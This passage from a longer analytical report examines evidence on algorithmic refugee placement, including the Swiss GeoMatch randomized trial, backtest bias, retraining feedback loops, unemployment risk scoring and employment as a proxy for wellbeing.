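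The standard method nevertheless produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range reported in earlier studies of refugee matching. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 backtest, produced the largest false gains. Evaluating the placements with models fitted to resampled versions of the same records reduced these gains but left them large.

Estimating a policy's benefit from a model's own predictions is common well beyond refugee placement. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that used data to choose a policy and then estimated its benefit. All but two made the estimate this way.

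The simulation shows that this method can produce a large estimated gain where none exists. Bastani and colleagues point out that this does not rule out a benefit from real refugee matching. Real refugees probably suit some places better than others. For example, the 2018 study found that speaking French helped African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

### A second look at the American gains

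Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the team behind the backtest, which responded by re-estimating the American gains with methods that don't assume the model's predictions are correct. The simplest is inverse probability weighting. Suppose the algorithm picks Denver for 100 refugees, and the agency used to send 5% of refugees there regardless of their prospects. Then about five of the 100 actually went to Denver. The method counts each of their outcomes 20 times to represent all 100.

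This avoids the winner's curse, but the result depends on a small number of people. A second method, augmented weighting, starts from the model's predictions and uses the same people's outcomes to correct their average error. If the agency's past placement probabilities are right, the correction works even when the model predicts poorly.

Bansak and colleagues applied both methods to the original 2018 models and to newer ones. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. About 34% of the refugees had found work under their actual placements.

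| Models and assignment | Model's own prediction | Weighting | Augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, each group assigned at once | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Newer models, each group assigned at once | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Newer models, cases assigned as they arrived | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

The full analysis includes 30 such estimates, which also differ in how they treat small locations and calculate past placement probabilities. All 30 are positive, but six have intervals that extend below zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the gains are stable and that the winner's curse did not produce the original result.

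There is fairly good evidence of some gain, but weak evidence of its size. The 30 estimates are not independent, because they reuse largely the same refugees and outcomes. The intervals are also too wide to rule out that the models seriously overstated the gain. A true gain of 6 points from the original assignments, less than half of what the models predicted, would be compatible with every estimate in the first row.

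### When matching would have done worse than the old system

An algorithm that helps on average can still do worse than the old system for a particular group of arrivals. In *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) call algorithmic matching harmful to a group if fewer of the group's members would have found work under it than under the system it replaced.

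In their 2024 draft, Lee and colleagues simulated placing groups of 100 refugees in ten American states. They gave the algorithm a deliberately poor model, which overstated everyone's chances by 60% in half the states and understated them by 60% in the others. To simulate the old system, they took the best possible placements and shuffled some of them to make the results worse.

| Share of the old system's placements shuffled | Groups harmed by the algorithm | Groups harmed if the algorithm knew the true chances |
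|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% |
| Half | 41% | 14% |
| All | 16% | 6% |

Even an algorithm that knows everyone's true chances harms some groups, because worse placements sometimes turn out well by luck. The last row is the most relevant to Switzerland and to refugees without family ties in the United States, since officials in those cases did not place people according to their job prospects. But the 60% errors are assumed and the refugees are simulated, so the 16% is not an estimate of harm in either country.

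Lee and colleagues also propose a remedy. For a past group whose outcomes are known, they adjust the predictions just enough that the algorithm doesn't move anyone who found work, so it cannot do worse than the old system. They use a neural network to approximate these adjustments for new arrivals, whose outcomes are still unknown. The network reduced the share of groups harmed from 41% to 34% when half of the placements were shuffled, but made no real difference when all of them were.

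### Where the researchers disagree

Much of this dispute arises because the two teams address different claims. Bastani and colleagues criticise a method of estimating gains, while Bansak and colleagues defend a particular estimate. Both teams accept weighting as a valid check when past placement was effectively random. Lee and colleagues' finding is compatible with either view, since the average can rise by several points even if many groups would have done better under the old system.

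The disagreement is about how far to trust a model's own prediction of the gain. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their predictions avoided the winner's curse because their models pull estimates towards the average. A model that understates how much places differ for a given person will also understate the benefit of a good match. This is possible, but the boosted trees in Bastani and colleagues' simulation had similar features and still produced the largest false gains. Pulling estimates towards the average can therefore offset the curse in some data sets but not others.

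The re-estimation also covered only American placements, so the Swiss prediction of 26% remained unchecked until the trial.

### How the Swiss trial worked

The State Secretariat for Migration ran the trial as part of its ordinary work between January 2020 and June 2023. A case was eligible if it included an adult, had received protection after the fast-track asylum procedure, and could go to any canton. When an officer entered an eligible case, a computer randomly assigned it to the treatment or control arm with equal probability. In the treatment arm, GeoMatch recommended a canton. In the control arm, the software recommended one drawn at random from the available slots, which approximates the usual procedure.

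The researchers divided the slots into two identical sets of quotas, one for the treatment arm and one for the control arm. If a canton had ten slots for Afghans, for example, each arm got five. So a treated refugee could not take a slot from a control refugee, and the algorithm could not raise employment by sending more people to cantons with strong economies.

Both kinds of recommendation looked the same on the officer's screen, and neither officers nor refugees knew which kind a case had received. Officers followed about 97% of the recommendations in each arm. The blinding prevented officers from treating the two groups differently, but because of it the trial cannot show whether officers would follow the advice as often if they knew it came from an algorithm.

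The analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete three-year records, which included 2,156 adults. Their average age on arrival was 28, 84% were men, and more than half came from Afghanistan. Only about 2.5% of adults in each arm were missing from the register after three years, so differences in who left Switzerland are unlikely to explain the results.

### What the trial found

The main outcome was the share of months that a case's adults spent in work during the three years after placement. This share was 22.3% in the control arm and 2.2 percentage points higher in the treatment arm, or about 24 extra days of work per adult over the three years. The table shows this and other results from Bansak and colleagues.

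| Outcome | Year of placement | Control arm | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 2020–2023 | 22.3% | 2.2 (0.05 to 4.3) |
| Share of months in work over three years | 2022–2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) |
| An adult in work at 36 months | 2020–2023 | 47.7% | 5.2 (1.1 to 9.2) |
| An adult in work at 36 months | 2022–2023 | 48.4% | 5.5 (0.2 to 10.8) |
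| An adult held one job for at least six months | 2020–2023 | 40.2% | 5.6 (1.5 to 9.6) |
| An adult had an open-ended contract at three years | 2020–2023 | 34.7% | 4.5 (0.5 to 8.4) |

Employment was similar in the two arms during the first year, then became higher in the treatment arm. The tool had little measurable effect on whether anyone in a case ever worked. The share of cases in which someone did rose by 2.3 points (interval −1.6 to 6.1). Gains were clearer in lasting jobs, which suggests that better placement helped people keep work or find steadier work.

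The main result is only just statistically significant. If the analysis counts each adult separately instead of averaging within cases, the gain is 1.95 points and the interval runs from −0.1 to 4.0. The researchers registered the main outcome before they received any employment data, so they could not have chosen it based on the results. They had not registered the 36-month, job-length and contract measures, or the comparison between years of placement, so the general pattern is more convincing than any one of those figures.

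### The pandemic cohorts

The trial began two months before Switzerland closed its shops and restaurants. For the average case from 2020, pandemic restrictions covered 81% of the first two years. That share fell to 28% for cases from 2021 and less than 1% for later ones. Over three years, the tool had no detectable effect on the 2020 and 2021 cohorts and a clear positive effect on the 2022 and 2023 cohorts.

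Bansak and colleagues attribute the difference to models fitted to data from before the pandemic changed the economy. Many refugees in Switzerland find their first jobs in hotels and restaurants, which pandemic restrictions hit hardest. In all years, the tool assigned people to cantons that the models ranked highly for them. But among the 2020 and 2021 cases, people in the highest-ranked cantons did no better than people in cantons ranked somewhat lower. In the later cohorts, a higher rank was associated with more employment.

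This explanation is plausible, and the registered plan included a warning about the problem. But the gap between the earlier and later cohorts is statistically significant only with the planned adjustments (p = 0.039, versus p = 0.070 without them), so chance may account for part of it.

The pandemic may have delayed the benefit of a good placement without removing it. At 36 months, the gain was 5.2 points for all cohorts and 5.5 for the later ones, which implies roughly 4.7 for the 2020 and 2021 cases, though this last estimate is very uncertain. By then, even the earliest of these refugees were looking for work in a reopened economy.

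### How the predictions compare with the trial

The trial's closest equivalent to the backtest outcome is the share of individual adults with a job in the 36th month. That share was 44.8% in the control arm and 4.6 points higher in the treatment arm, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5. The 11-point gain predicted in the backtest is above this interval. The relative gains, 73% in the backtest and about 10% in the trial, differ even more, mainly because only 15% of the backtest group had work under their actual placements. From that 15% baseline, a gain of 4.6 points would have been a rise of about 31%.

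The winner's curse may have inflated the backtest, but the trial cannot show by how much, because the two also differed in other ways:

- The backtest could send most of a national group to the cantons where its members did best, whereas the trial kept each main origin group's distribution across the cantons fixed.
- The backtest assigned a whole year's arrivals at once, while the real tool had to place each case before it knew who would come next.
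- The models in the trial used fewer personal characteristics and, at first, only records from before the pandemic.

A fairer comparison uses the deployed models' predictions for the cantons where people actually went. For the 2022 and 2023 cohorts, the models predicted that the treatment arm would spend 3.0 percentage points more of its time in work than the control arm, and the measured gain was 3.9 points. Because the same models were used to choose the placements, the winner's curse could have inflated the predicted gain, but it was lower than the measured one. One reason may be that tight quotas gave the algorithm fewer chances to choose placements whose predictions were too high by chance.

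This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison with an interval from 1.1 to 6.7, so the true gain could be anywhere from just over a third of the prediction to more than twice the prediction. The results were also more favourable for the later cohorts than for those of 2020 and 2021, when the models predicted a gain but the measured effect was close to zero. A backtest on earlier records could not have shown this, because nothing in those records resembled the pandemic.

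### What fixed quotas can and cannot show about wider use

Each canton's share of asylum cases roughly follows its population, from 17.9% for Zurich to 0.2% for Appenzell Innerrhoden. A national rollout under the same quotas would, like the trial, leave each canton's total and mix of origins unchanged. The trial is therefore much better evidence about such a rollout than an ordinary trial of job advice would be.

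A full rollout might work better than the trial. Each arm had only half of the cases and slots, and a larger pool contains more good matches.

The trial does not measure how the tool affects anyone other than the refugees it places. Half of the eligible cases in every canton received the algorithm's recommendations, so the treated share did not vary between cantons. Judging from this design, the trial cannot separate the direct effect from spillovers.

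Separate quotas keep the two arms from competing for slots, but refugees from both arms looked for jobs in the same cantons. As in the trials of job advice, any job that a treated refugee took from a control refugee would widen the employment gap between the arms without putting more refugees in work.

Refugees in one arm of the trial probably took few jobs from those in the other. Even Zurich received only about 100 eligible cases a year, and the refugees mostly found work in large sectors such as hospitality, cleaning and construction. They competed for those jobs mainly with other refugees, other immigrants and local workers who were outside the trial. Any jobs these people lost to refugees in the trial would not affect the measured gain, but would reduce the benefit to the country.

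Such losses would also lower the trial's estimated savings. Bansak and colleagues value each extra month of work at 1,950 Swiss francs in lower support payments and higher taxes and contributions. They assume a running cost of 50 francs per adult and estimate a net saving of about 1,300 francs per adult, with a return of 27 to 1. This calculation assumes that nobody else loses work. If half of the extra months of work were taken from other people who then needed similar support, the net saving would fall to roughly 630 francs per adult, still far more than the running cost.

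Spillovers could also make the measured gain too small. If treated refugees who found work passed job leads to compatriots in the control arm, both arms would benefit and the gap between them would narrow.

The trial provides the least evidence about placement without quotas. Its registered plan described the result as a lower bound on what a less constrained version might achieve. Looser rules would allow better predicted matches. Bansak and colleagues cite research in which placing refugees on the side of Switzerland's French–German language border that matched their language more than doubled their employment over five years. But without quotas, the tool would send many more French speakers to the same few cantons, where they might compete for the same jobs. The quotas limited both the gains in the trial and this crowding, so a version without them could do better or worse.

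### A trial that varies treatment intensity

A follow-up trial could measure spillovers by giving the algorithm a larger share of the slots in some cantons than in others. One version would work as follows:

1. Pair cantons that are similar in size, language and labour market.
2. In each pair, draw one canton at random and reserve 75% of its eligible slots for the algorithm, with the same percentage for every origin group. Reserve 25% in the other canton. Fill the remaining slots at random, as in the first trial.
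3. Keep every canton's total and its mix of origins unchanged. If the cantons in a pair have equal numbers of slots, half of all slots still belong to the algorithm, so each new case can have an equal chance of entering either arm.
4. After two years, swap the percentages within each pair, so that each canton can be compared with itself.

The main comparison would be between refugees placed at random in the two periods. The two groups would be similar, so if refugees found less work when the algorithm filled 75% of the slots around them, that would be evidence of displacement. Register data could show whether refugees outside the trial, and other workers in the same occupations, also lost jobs.

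This design would have trouble detecting small spillovers. St Gallen, one of the larger cantons, receives about 36 eligible cases a year. Raising the share placed by the algorithm from 25% to 75% would add 18 algorithmic placements. At a gain of about five percentage points, about one more case would have someone in work. No comparison of local employment could detect the loss of a single job elsewhere. Even the comparison among randomly placed refugees would be imprecise, because there are only 26 cantons, the largest six receive about 60% of cases, and a canton like Zurich has few close matches.

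By the same arithmetic, the tool can probably do little harm to other workers under strict quotas, because it changes so few outcomes in any one canton. Large spillovers are more likely if the rules on origin change. A more informative trial would therefore also vary how many members of an origin group go to a canton. In some pairs of cantons, for instance, one could take 50% more Afghans and fewer people from other groups, while the other did the reverse, with both totals unchanged. That would test whether a model's predictions still hold when the algorithm concentrates similar people in one place. The cantons would have to agree, and placement law provides for balancing origin groups between them.

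## Retraining on outcomes that earlier recommendations produced

Bansak and colleagues describe retraining the Swiss placement tool's models roughly every quarter during the trial, using the newest government records but keeping the method, inputs and goal fixed. This creates a cycle in which a refugee goes to a recommended canton, the government records how much that person works there, and a later model learns from the record.

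As the tool's own placements fill the records, the records may no longer show how some people would fare elsewhere. A model retrained on these records may attribute newcomers' success to a place when they would have succeeded anywhere. Conditions may also change before the outcomes arrive.

The cycle is slow when outcomes take years to observe. The Swiss models predict employment over three years, so a model trained only on complete records excludes anyone who arrived in the last three years. A refugee placed in January 2020 could first enter the training data in January 2023, and the trial ended that June. Only 291 of the 2,000 cases analysed were from 2020, and the algorithm recommended the canton for about half of them. Even if every eligible trial case were included, a training set of complete records would have consisted almost entirely of placements made without an algorithm. American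 tools predict employment after 90 days, so their recommendations can affect the next model within months.

### When a type of person disappears from a place's records

Suppose an agency places 200 cooks and 200 welders a year in two towns, Coast and Valley, which both have room for everyone. Suppose also that a person's chance of work doesn't depend on how many others come. Early records from random placement show that cooks do better in Coast and welders in Valley, so the tool sends all the cooks to Coast and all the welders to Valley. Some years later, hotels open in Valley and a cook's chance of work there rises to 65%.

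The last column of the table shows what the tool predicts if it fits a separate model to each town's recent records, as the Swiss tool does for each canton.

| Type and town | True chance at first | True chance now | Recent arrivals per year | Prediction from recent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks in Coast | 50% | 50% | 200 | 50% |
| Cooks in Valley | 40% | 65% | 0 | 45% |
| Welders in Coast | 30% | 30% | 0 | 50% |
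| Welders in Valley | 45% | 45% | 200 | 45% |

Valley's recent records contain only welders, so its model predicts a 45% chance of finding work for everyone and does not account for the new hotel jobs. Coast's model was trained only on cooks, so it predicts 50% for a welder whose true chance is 30%. The retrained tool would therefore send the welders to Coast too, and about 30 fewer of them would find work that year. Keeping the old records in the training data would prevent this mistake, but in those records a cook's chance in Valley is 40%, so the tool would still not account for the hotel jobs.

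Real systems would lose such comparisons more gradually. Swiss quotas keep several national groups spread across the cantons, so the tool cannot send every Afghan to the same canton. A narrower group, such as older married Afghans, could still become rare in a canton's records.

The agency also loses its means of judging the tool. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared matching with the default policy agencies had used. Once the tool replaces that policy, the agency gets no new records of how people fare under the old policy, and the existing records become outdated.

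### What it costs to keep placing some people at random

An agency can preserve the comparison by placing a small share of people at random. If it tosses a coin to choose the town for one newcomer in ten, about ten cooks a year go to Valley and ten welders to Coast. While the original predictions are correct, this loses about 2.5 jobs a year out of 190. After the hotels open, it takes about 40 cooks, or four years, to distinguish Valley's 15-point advantage from chance. Sending all the cooks there could then add as many as 30 jobs a year.

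The Swiss trial gives a more realistic estimate of how much work refugees would lose through randomisation, because its control arm placed half of the cases at random within the quotas. When each adult is counted separately, algorithmic placement added about 21 days of work over three years, so randomising one case in ten would lose about 2.1 days per adult on average. But the trial enrolled nearly 600 cases a year, so randomising a tenth of them would provide only about two cases per canton each year, too few to learn much about any particular type of refugee. The trial's roughly 1,000 control cases are much more useful for training future models.

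When the agency randomises placements, it knowingly sends particular people to places where the model predicts worse outcomes for them. It could reduce the expected harm by randomising only between places with nearly equal predictions, but then it would never test a place that the model wrongly ranks far down the list.

Some useful variation in placements comes from rules that agencies need anyway, such as avoiding backlogs. Bansak and Paulson (2020), in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, replayed the last 500 arrivals of 2016 at a US agency in 100 random orders. Across the 100 runs, the average case went to 8.17 different places under an algorithm that aimed only to maximise employment, and to 13.3 under one that also avoided backlogs. A person's placement then depends partly on who arrived earlier, which is unrelated to that person's prospects. Places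 that the algorithm never picks for a given type of person, whatever the arrival order, remain untested for that type.

Officers' overrides provide less evidence. Swiss officers rejected about 3% of recommendations, which would be fewer than 20 cases a year across 26 cantons. The officers also had reasons for these rejections, so the people they moved may differ from the people whose recommendations they accepted.

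### Crediting a place with its newcomers' advantages

Suppose 100 refugees arrive in a canton where a typical refugee has a 40% chance of finding work. Officers overrode the tool to send ten of them there because relatives had promised those ten jobs, and all ten start work. Of the other 90, 36 find work, so the recorded employment rate is 46%. A model retrained on these records will rate the canton six points too high and recommend it to people who have no relatives there. If officers had sent only three of the 100 this way, the error would be about two points. An agency that records each override and its reason can leave such cases out of the training data.

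The tool's past choices distort the next model's estimates less if that model has all the inputs that the last one used. If the agency drops native language from the inputs, the next model may attribute the success of French speakers to the French-speaking cantons where the old model sent them.

Separating causes is harder when people act on the predictions they see. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when past data can reveal how much a prediction changed the outcome. In their simplest model,

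Y = g(X) + αŶ + noise,

where X stands for a person's recorded characteristics, Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the outcome and α for the strength of the prediction's effect.

If the records contain only X and Y, a new model's forecasts include the effect of the predictions people saw at the time. The forecasts become wrong when the service changes those predictions. With squared error, the average loss rises by α²*d*², where *d*² is the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. If α is 0.5 and every prediction changes by 20 percentage points, each forecast is off by a further 10 points.

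The service therefore has to record the predictions, but this alone is not enough. Suppose a jobseeker's score is always half of a skills measure X, and the outcome rises by 0.5 for each unit of X. Either skills (α = 0) or the score (α = 1) could account for the whole rise. Both explanations fit the data equally well because people with the same skills always have the same score.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the two effects can be separated:

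- **The predictions contain some randomness.** A service might add noise to protect privacy, for example, so that similar people get different scores.
- **The prediction formula is more complex than the direct effect of the characteristics.** If employment would otherwise change steadily with age, but the score jumps up and down with age, outcomes that follow the jumps reveal the score's effect.
- **The predictions take only a few values.** People just above and just below a cut-off see different labels, so analysts can compare them, as in the studies of Chile's school warnings.

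In these situations, an analyst can train an ordinary model with the old prediction as an extra input, then replace that input with a new system's predictions to estimate what would happen if the service used the new system. The training data must include the predictions people actually saw, because old scores recalculated with the current model would never have influenced anyone.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave spillovers to future work, so their method does not account for crowding. Refugee placement also needs a somewhat different record. Swiss officers saw a recommended canton, so the record needs to include which canton the tool recommended, which one the officer chose, and how likely the tool was to recommend each canton.

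### Whether a low score keeps people unemployed

Employment services in several countries predict who will stay unemployed for a long time. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) compares two ways of using these predictions. The Flemish service contacts the people at highest risk first. The Austrian service, the AMS, planned to offer only limited help to people with good prospects over the next six months or bad prospects over the next two years, and to concentrate support on everyone else. Its formula also lowered the predicted prospects of women with care obligations, but not those of men.

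Under the Austrian plan, people who stayed unemployed because they lacked help would appear in the next training data as evidence that similar people rarely find work.

Zezulka and Genin simulated both policies with Swiss records from 2003. They estimated the effects of six kinds of programme and then allocated places to 32,148 people under each policy. Vocational and computer courses each reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses by about 5. Job search and employment programmes raised the risk by 2 to 3 points. The table shows the results when each person gets the most effective programme that still has room.

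| Policy | Long-term unemployed | Gap between women and men | Long-term unemployed, five times as many places | Gap, five times as many places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish (highest risk first) | 38.6% | 3.2 points | 34.6% | 0.9 points |
| Austrian (middle risk first) | 38.6% | 3.4 points | 34.6% | 1.2 points |

In the original records, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 points. The Austrian policy put people at high risk last, but this did not make it more efficient, which undermines the main argument for the policy.

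These estimates suggest that a low score would harm someone who lost a place on a good course because of it, but someone who missed a job search programme might be better off. Job search was by far the most common programme in the records, and the most effective courses were the smallest, so relatively few people had a good place to lose. The policy also has little effect on the overall unemployment rate, because someone else takes each lost place.

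Retraining might change the scores only a little. Suppose a group's risk of long-term unemployment is 60% without a course and 49% with one, and a fifth of the group used to get a course. The group's average risk in the old records is 57.8%. If the service stops offering courses to this group, the average in the new records is 60%. The more serious problem is that nobody in the new records took a course, so the service cannot learn from them that courses reduce the group's risk by 11 percentage points.

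The simulation covers one round of decisions and does not retrain the model. It also assumes that the courses stay equally effective when the service offers more places. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that this assumption would fail if a programme helped some people while making others worse off, and they cite the French counselling trial. The results with five times as many places are therefore the least certain. The study shows how a low score could keep someone unemployed, but it has no data on what happened to the people the Austrian system scored.

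### Why a fixed admission rule becomes harder to predict

A model can also go out of date because the competition changes. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) shows that this happens even if a school never changes its admission rule. A pupil who would have been admitted last year may be rejected this year because stronger pupils applied. This is a form of concept drift, in which the same characteristics lead to different outcomes at different times.

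They use two measures of how strongly a rule depends on the other applicants:

- **Instability** is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one more person applies.
- **Variability** is the number of different admitted applicants who could lose their place to a newcomer, depending on who the newcomer is.

A school that admits the pupils with the highest grades has an instability of 1 and a variability of 1. Any better newcomer displaces the same pupil, the lowest-ranked of those admitted. If the school fills half its seats by English scores and half by maths scores, its variability is 2, because a strong English pupil and a strong maths pupil may displace different pupils.

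Instability is higher when a school wants a balanced team. Suppose a music programme wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but has run out of cellists, so it fills its last two seats with bassists. If another cellist applies, the programme can admit that cellist and a previously rejected violinist in place of the bassists, which changes the results of three other applicants.

Dong and colleagues prove that a model that judges each applicant separately against a fixed cut-off cannot fully represent a rule for allocating limited seats. A model that ranks all current applicants and admits the top ones can represent a rule based on a single ranking, but not a rule with higher instability or variability.

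They tested this on data from 199 New York high school programmes, covering 58,500 pupils in the 2021 admissions cycle and 57,331 in 2022. A simulator kept the admission rules fixed. They trained models on the 2021 results, then gradually replaced the 2021 applicants with those from 2022. They simulated each rule at every programme, so differences between programmes could not explain the pattern.

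| Admission rule | Variability | Model accuracy as the applicants changed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 1 | Barely fell |
| One ranking, with some seats prioritising pupils in the city's diversity scheme | 2 | Fell more |
| Separate rankings favouring pupils with low, medium and high grades | 3 | Fell more again |
| Separate rankings by grades and diversity status | 6 | Fell only slightly more than with three rankings |

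When seats were limited, accuracy fell even for the 2021 pupils used to train the models. These pupils had the same grades but faced different competitors. Under artificial rules without a limit on seats, accuracy stayed roughly constant. Accuracy fell more under an artificial rule with an instability of 5 than under the city's real rules, which all have an instability of 1.

Grade inflation made the problem worse. By 2022, more than half of pupils were in the top grade band, and models with a fixed cut-off failed badly for programmes that select by grades. Ranking the current applicants largely fixed this failure for the simplest rules.

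New York avoids the modelling problem in its offer likelihoods because it simulates its known admission rules. It still has to guess who will apply, so some of the caps on recommendations could fall to zero when the researchers updated the applications. Employers and universities that rely on human judgement have no exact rule to simulate.

Dong and colleagues' data come from before the city introduced offer likelihoods, so they show the effect of changes in who applies without feedback from that tool. A recommender can cause the same kind of change by sending new applicants to a programme. Retraining on last year's admissions would then fit the model to last year's competition.

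### Learning before the final outcomes arrive

Refugee placement has a similar problem, because the labour market can change while an agency waits for results. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, compare three ways to predict employment over two years. The standard method uses older arrivals, whose two-year outcomes are complete. A second uses first-year employment among more recent arrivals as a substitute. The third combines them:

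1. Use the older arrivals to learn how first-year employment and personal characteristics predict employment over two years.
2. Apply this relationship to the more recent arrivals, whose first-year employment is known, to estimate their two-year results.
3. Train the final model to predict those estimates from characteristics known on arrival.

Suppose earlier arrivals who worked in their first year were employed for 60% of their first two years, and the others for 10%. If 20% of one type of refugee worked in the first year, refugees of that type were employed for an average of 20% of the two years. If the share who worked in the first year rises to 30% among recent arrivals of that type, the combined method predicts an average of 25%, while the standard method still predicts 20%.

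The error of the combined method is approximately

κ₁ × *V*(Y₂ given Y₁ and X) + κ₂ × *V*(Y₂ given X).

Here κ₁ measures the change between the older and the recent arrivals, and κ₂ measures the change between the recent arrivals and today's. Y₁ and Y₂ are the one-year and two-year outcomes, and *V* is the variation in Y₂ that remains after accounting for the listed information. The standard method has the larger *V*(Y₂ given X) in both terms. The combined method therefore helps more when first-year employment predicts the two-year outcome well, but no method removes the second term.

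The three researchers tested the methods on people who arrived in the Netherlands between June and August 2018. A model making predictions at that time could use two-year outcomes only for people who had arrived before June 2016, but first-year outcomes for arrivals up to June 2017. The combined method's average squared error was 20% to 25% lower than either alternative's. It also produced the largest predicted gain in employment, with the method based on first-year outcomes close behind. The employment gains come from a backtest, so they are weaker evidence than the improvement in accuracy.

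Training on recent arrivals can fail if they lived through an unusual period that has since ended. After a pandemic, for example, older records might be a better guide. The Swiss trial's pandemic cohorts show how much such a period can matter. Bansak and colleagues still recommend testing shorter-term outcomes in future versions of the Swiss tool, because these outcomes would allow faster updates.

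Local change is also hard to detect in cantons with few arrivals. *CTRL Your Shift* (Jain, Bansak and colleagues, 2025) first fits one model to all locations, then adds a correction for each location, learned from that location and others with similar prediction errors. The paper tests the method on asylum seekers placed in Switzerland between 2018 and 2022. It looks at people whom each model ranked in the top fifth for the canton where they went, because a better model should pick out people who did well there.

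With random forests, which average many decision trees, 40.1% of the people the new method picked out found some work within two years, compared with 37.5% using a separate model for each canton and 39.4% using one model for all cantons. A simpler version that corrected each canton separately reached 40.0%, so grouping similar cantons added almost nothing here. Most of the improvement over separate models came from sharing data across the whole country.

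Sharing data can also help when a type of person disappears from one place's records, because the model can use records from other places. In the earlier example, the model might predict from the records of other towns with hotels that cooks would do well in Valley. The agency would still have to send some cooks there to find out whether they do.

### Which parts of the cycle researchers have observed

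No study has yet shown a harmful retraining loop in a deployed placement system, but researchers have observed several of the steps separately. Swiss officers turned nearly all recommendations into placements, and the tool's models were retrained while it was in use. Dutch employment patterns changed between cohorts, and New York's changing applicant pools made admissions harder to predict in simulations. It remains a hypothesis that whole types of people disappear from a place's records in these systems, and that retraining makes low scores self-confirming.

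The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring because most refugee tools have been pilots, and the Swiss trial ended before many of its own three-year outcomes could enter the training data. The trial's quotas and random control arm also preserved comparisons that a less restricted system might lose.

Ordinary accuracy checks could miss a feedback loop even in a system that has run for years, because a model can be accurate for the places it recommends but wrong about the others, as in the two-town example. An agency that places some people at random could check by measuring each new model's errors separately for those people and for people placed by the tool. If errors grew only in the random group, the model's predictions would be getting worse for the places it doesn't recommend.

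## Employment and income as stand-ins for wellbeing

Employment and income are proxy objectives, measurable quantities that a system maximises instead of what people ultimately want, such as wellbeing. A placement tool could predict employment perfectly and still send people to places where they are unhappy.

Agencies have practical reasons to use employment and income. Governments already record both. The Swiss trial took its main outcome from official registers, and Canada links immigrants' arrival records to their tax returns. Agencies also have to show results on these measures. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2019) describes early employment as a core goal of the US resettlement programme. The figures are also available quickly. American tools predict whether a refugee will have a job after 90 days, whereas researchers studying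 a US housing experiment waited at least ten years before asking the adults how happy they were.

Strasser Ceballos and Kern cite a scheme that divides integration into six dimensions: psychological, economic, political, social, linguistic and navigational (finding one's way around the new country). Having a job is only part of the economic dimension.

| What matters | How employment or income can miss it |
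|---|---|
| Job quality | A month of insecure night shifts counts as a month in work. Income reflects the pay but not the hours or the danger. |
| Safety | Neither figure falls because a neighbourhood is violent. |
| Family | A well-paid job may be hours away from relatives. |
| Language | Some people work for years without learning the local language. |
| Belonging | Neither figure reflects friendship or hostility from neighbours. |
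| Staying by choice | Records may show that someone stayed, but not whether they wanted to or were free to leave. |

School recommendations have similar gaps. New York's system, for instance, defined a high-performing school by its graduation rate and its ratings for college readiness and safety.

### What a weak proxy costs

Suppose a person could live in any of *k* places. Each place has a proxy value, such as the income the person would earn there, and a level of wellbeing that the person would have there. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages across places. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a place one standard deviation above average on the proxy is, on average, ρ standard deviations above average on wellbeing. Choosing the place with the highest proxy value therefore gains

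ρ × *m*ₖ,

where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.85 for three places, 1.54 for ten and 1.98 for 26, the number of Swiss cantons.

If the proxy's correlation with wellbeing (ρ) is 0.3, choosing among 26 places by the proxy gains about 0.6 standard deviations of wellbeing, compared with about 2.0 for choosing on wellbeing itself. Adding places barely helps. Doubling the number to 52 raises the gain from 0.59 to 0.68, and raising ρ from 0.30 to 0.34 would do the same. If ρ is negative, the tool does worse than drawing a place at random, and extra places make the result worse still.

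Prediction errors reduce the gain further, because a tool chooses by predicted income, not actual income. If the two correlate at 0.5 and the errors are unrelated to wellbeing, the effective correlation is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the gain halves to 0.3 standard deviations. Limited slots also reduce the gain, since not everyone can have their best place. The gain is measured in standard deviations of one person's wellbeing across places, so if location makes little difference to how happy someone is, even a gain of two standard deviations is small.

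ρ can change when many people follow the recommendations. Suppose one city pays newcomers $500 a month more than another and its rents are $300 higher, leaving them $200 a month better off there. If a recommender sends so many people to the better-paid city that rents rise by another $300, newcomers will be $100 worse off there than in the other city, and existing tenants may pay more too. The income records would still show a $500 advantage, so retraining the model would not change its advice. Crowding in the job market, by contrast, would appear in the records as lower pay or employment. If rents rose like this in most high-income places, ρ would fall and might become negative. ρ could also rise, for example if newcomers built a welcoming community where jobs were plentiful.

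### Moves that made people happier but no richer

Moving to Opportunity, the US housing voucher experiment, shows that income and wellbeing do not always change together. From 1994 to 1998 it enrolled 4,604 low-income families living in public housing in very poor neighbourhoods of five cities. A lottery decided which families were offered vouchers to move. *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults* (Ludwig, 2012) reports on interviews with 3,273 of the adults 10 to 15 years later.

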